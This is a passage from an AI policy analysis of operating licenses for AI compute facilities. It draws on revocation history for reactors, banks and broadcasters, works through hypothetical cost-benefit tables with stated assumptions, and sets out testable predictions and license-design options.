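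The same mobility could protect customers when a site closes, because a developer can serve them from other facilities if those have spare chips. In 2026, though, chips were scarce, and a gigawatt of spare capacity would be very hard to find. A facility that only trains models is easier to close because the public doesn't use it directly.

Chips also lose much of their value in the time a revocation case can take. If they lose 30% of their value each year, 34% of the original value is left after a three-year case and 8% after a seven-year case like WLBT's. An owner that can keep operating during the case could use up most of its chips' useful life before losing the license. It would also have replaced the models in dispute several times, which would make old evidence look irrelevant.

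A developer could argue in court that officials were punishing its opinions, as ABC did successfully. Anthropic might have had grounds for such a claim in June, because it was already fighting the Defense Department in court over limits on military use of its models. But judges usually hesitate to overrule officials on national security threats, and Mayer Brown thought the government's fears about these models had some factual basis. Anthropic did not sue over the June order, so its experience gives little idea of whether a free speech claim would have overcome the security argument.

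### Two invented facilities

The revocation test gives very different results for a gigawatt campus that serves one leading developer and a small company that resells computing power. Suppose inspectors find serious security violations at both. In the table, q is the regulator's chance of winning, and every input is an assumption.

| Quantity | Campus | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| q (assumed) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
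| B, harm that only revocation prevents (assumed) | $3 billion | $60 million |
| C, third-party harm (assumed) | $5 billion | $5 million |
| L, regulator's legal costs (assumed) | $50 million | $10 million |
| V, the license's value to its holder (assumed) | $20 billion | $30 million |
| K, holder's legal costs (assumed) | $100 million | $2 million |
| Net gain from revocation (calculated) | −$1.25 billion | $34 million |
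| Most the holder would pay to settle (calculated) | $12.1 billion | $26 million |

The reseller loses its license because the regulator expects to gain $34 million from revocation, more than the reseller would pay to avoid it. The reseller's customers can rent chips elsewhere. If the reseller had hidden who those customers were, the regulator could put little trust in its promises, so the example uses a B that is large for the reseller's size.

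Revoking the campus's license would do more harm than good. The owner would concede nothing if it were sure the regulator agreed, but it can't see the regulator's estimate of B. If the owner thought there was even a 5% chance of losing the license, it would pay up to $1 billion to remove the risk, plus whatever it saved in legal costs. The regulator would gladly accept a new security system and resident inspectors.

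The result for the campus depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes the original campus as stated, and these numbers are also assumptions.

| Assumed change | Net gain from revocation |
|---|---|
| q rises to 0.95 | −$1.95 billion |
| The campus only trains models, so C is $500 million | $1.45 billion |
| Backup capacity cuts C to $1 billion | $1.15 billion |
| Backup cuts C to $1 billion, and a power to suspend cuts B to $500 million | −$350 million |
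| Revocation also removes a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster | $10.75 billion |

In the first row, C is larger than B, so a stronger legal case makes matters worse. In the last row, the disaster adds $20 billion to B, which outweighs everything else. But two reasonable officials could disagree about whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 0.01%, and at 0.01% revocation would again be a mistake. The decision on a large facility could therefore depend mostly on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

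### Predictions that could prove false

If a government creates an operating license for compute facilities, the record supports seven predictions. A "large" operator is one of the ten with the most computing power.

| Prediction | Condition | It would be wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Small operators lose licenses first | The law covers small facilities | Two of the first ten formal losses hit large operators |
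| Serious cases against large operators end in negotiated terms or a sale | The regulator may choose a lesser sanction | More than a fifth end in formal loss |
| The regulator suspends before it revokes | The law allows suspension before a hearing | It revokes a large operator's license without suspending it first |
| Suspensions of facilities with many customers last weeks or months | A software change can fix the problem | One such suspension lasts over a year |
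| Contested revocations of large operators take over three years | Operators can keep running until courts finish | Most finish within a year |
| Most operators that formally lose licenses have lied to the regulator | The regulator relies on operators' own reports | Most formal losses involve no false statement |
| Administrative cancellations outnumber formal losses | Licenses lapse when a facility closes or stops paying fees | Formal losses are more common after ten years |

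The first and last predictions are the safest. Nearly every explanation of the record implies that small licensees are easier to remove, and facilities full of aging chips will often close for business reasons. The prediction about lying is weaker. Lying was central to RKO's fall and Daiwa's expulsion, but Rabobank and Point Beach's owner kept their licenses despite giving regulators incomplete or inaccurate information.

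The fourth prediction differs from the reactor record, in which some shutdowns lasted for years. Reactor owners had to repair pipes, wiring and whole management systems, whereas Anthropic needed about two weeks to train a new filter. Poor physical security or a disloyal workforce at a compute facility would take longer to fix, so the prediction applies only to problems that a software change can solve.

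The June episode fits the third and fourth predictions and the one about negotiated terms. It doesn't test them, because it happened before they were made and the government was restricting models rather than a facility.

### How the analogy could fail

Revocation could be much more common for AI compute facilities than it has been for nuclear plants, banks and broadcasters. The NRC, the Comptroller and the FCC mostly dealt with harm they could roughly estimate. If officials came to believe that a facility might help someone start a pandemic, or that its AI was escaping human control, they would probably close it before settling what to do about its customers. In 1979 the NRC shut five reactors as a precaution against a possible earthquake.

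Officials could also move faster than the older regulators. The Commerce Department didn't need a hearing to stop Anthropic, and a facility license backed by similar national-security powers might not require a hearing either. Public opinion might help them too. Few people wanted the government to close their bank, but many communities are angry about data centers, and a politician who closed one might gain votes.

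But revocation could also be even rarer than for reactors. The government wants to use the most capable models, and it wants American companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. Even the 2024 bill, which would have let officials ban dangerous models, declared that the US industry should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries. Security officials could therefore protect a large operator from losing its license. They might accept poor safety practices at a facility that ran important military or intelligence work, because moving that work to another facility would take a long time.

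The regulator would also have trouble finding violations. NRC inspectors can see a corroded pipe, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is running a weather forecast or training a dangerous model. The regulator would have to rely on logs that the operator controls, and relying on the operator in this way led the NRC to underestimate the danger at Davis-Besse. In the June case, researchers at Amazon gave the warning, so rivals and business partners may be the best source of evidence, as they were against RKO, though they may also exaggerate.

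State regulators might not be able to act on AI when federal ones hesitate. In banking, New York helped expel Daiwa and threatened Standard Chartered's license on its own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill on federal oversight of advanced AI, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. In November one of its sponsors outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. If the original version passed, a large operator would face fewer regulators.

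The risk of disaster and the government's dependence on AI would both grow as models improved, so it is hard to say which would matter more. Together they could lead a regulator to overlook almost everything at large facilities and then, after a frightening incident, close several at once.

### License terms that would change the prediction

Congress could make revocation more or less likely by changing the terms of the license. Each of these five terms affects a different part of the test, and each would also help an official who wanted to punish a critic.

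| License term | What it changes | Main cost | Room for political misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short terms | Raises q and shortens the wait for a renewal case | Investors demand higher returns | Frequent chances to threaten an owner |
| Burden of proof on the operator | Raises q, lowers L | Some safe facilities close | Officials need little evidence |
| Immediate suspension | Cuts delay, lowers B | Customers lose service before anyone proves a violation | Officials can punish first and explain later |
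| Separate licenses for site and operator | Lowers C, raises B | A new operator must learn the site | Officials choose who takes over |
| Backup capacity | Lowers C | Idle chips | Closing a critic's facility causes less protest |

A two-year license would give the regulator five renewal decisions in a decade, but it would speed up removal less than it seems, because the old license stays in force while a renewal is pending. Congress would also have to set a deadline for the decision. Without one, most large operators might run on old licenses for years, as Indian Point 1's owner did on paper.

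**The burden of proof.** Making the operator prove that its facility is safe would help the regulator where B is larger than C, but it wouldn't justify closing the original campus in the example. It could also be unfair, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so the regulator could refuse any license it liked. A narrower rule would make operators prove only things they can document, such as who used their chips and how they protect their models from theft.

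**Immediate suspension.** Delay can destroy most of the value of a revocation. Suppose the $3 billion of harm in the campus example would occur evenly over five years, and the owner keeps operating the campus during a three-year case. Revocation can then prevent only $1.2 billion of the harm. In the version with backup capacity, the net gain falls from $1.15 billion to $70 million. Suspending the license on the first day of the case avoids this loss.

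It would also make revocation rarer, as the NRC's shutdowns seem to have done for reactors. But customers would lose service even if the operator later won, so the regulator would have to count C in full, without discounting it for the chance that the operator wins.

Suspension gives officials the most room for abuse. Fable's withdrawal began 90 minutes after an order with a doubtful legal basis, and it ended before any judge ruled on it. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor his family had invested in. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions only with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It would also help if suspensions expired automatically, say after 30 days, unless a judge extended them. Officials could still act quickly in an emergency, but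 they would soon have to produce evidence.

A regulator could issue one license for owning a campus and another for operating it, because the owner is often not the developer whose models run there. If one license covered both, the regulator would have to close the whole site over misconduct by either company. With separate licenses, it could remove a bad operator and let another run the site, much as the FCC put an interim operator in charge of WLBT. The operator's license could also apply at every site it uses, so that an operator that lost its license couldn't move the same work to another building.

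A replacement operator would need access to extremely valuable models, and the developer might not trust it with them. Few companies could run a gigawatt campus at short notice, and most would be direct competitors of the operator the regulator had removed. Officials would be handing one of them a site worth tens of billions of dollars, so they would need a public process for choosing which.

**Backup capacity.** In the campus example, backup cuts the harm to third parties by $4 billion. Suppose this requires a reserve of idle chips equal to a tenth of a $40 billion campus, which also costs $4 billion. If the chance of ever closing the campus is 5%, the reserve saves an average of only $200 million. Keeping chips idle only for a revocation is a poor use of money, unless they also protect customers against fires and power cuts.

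A cheaper way is for large operators to agree in advance to pause some of their own training when another facility closes and lend the freed chips to its customers. Training can usually wait a few weeks, unlike a hospital's software. The license could require such agreements and regular drills in which customers switch to another facility or an older model. The Kill Switch Act already requires officials to consider making companies maintain the ability to switch dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. A regulator that had watched a successful drill would know much more about C than the Treasury did when prosecutors asked what effects a case against HSBC might have.
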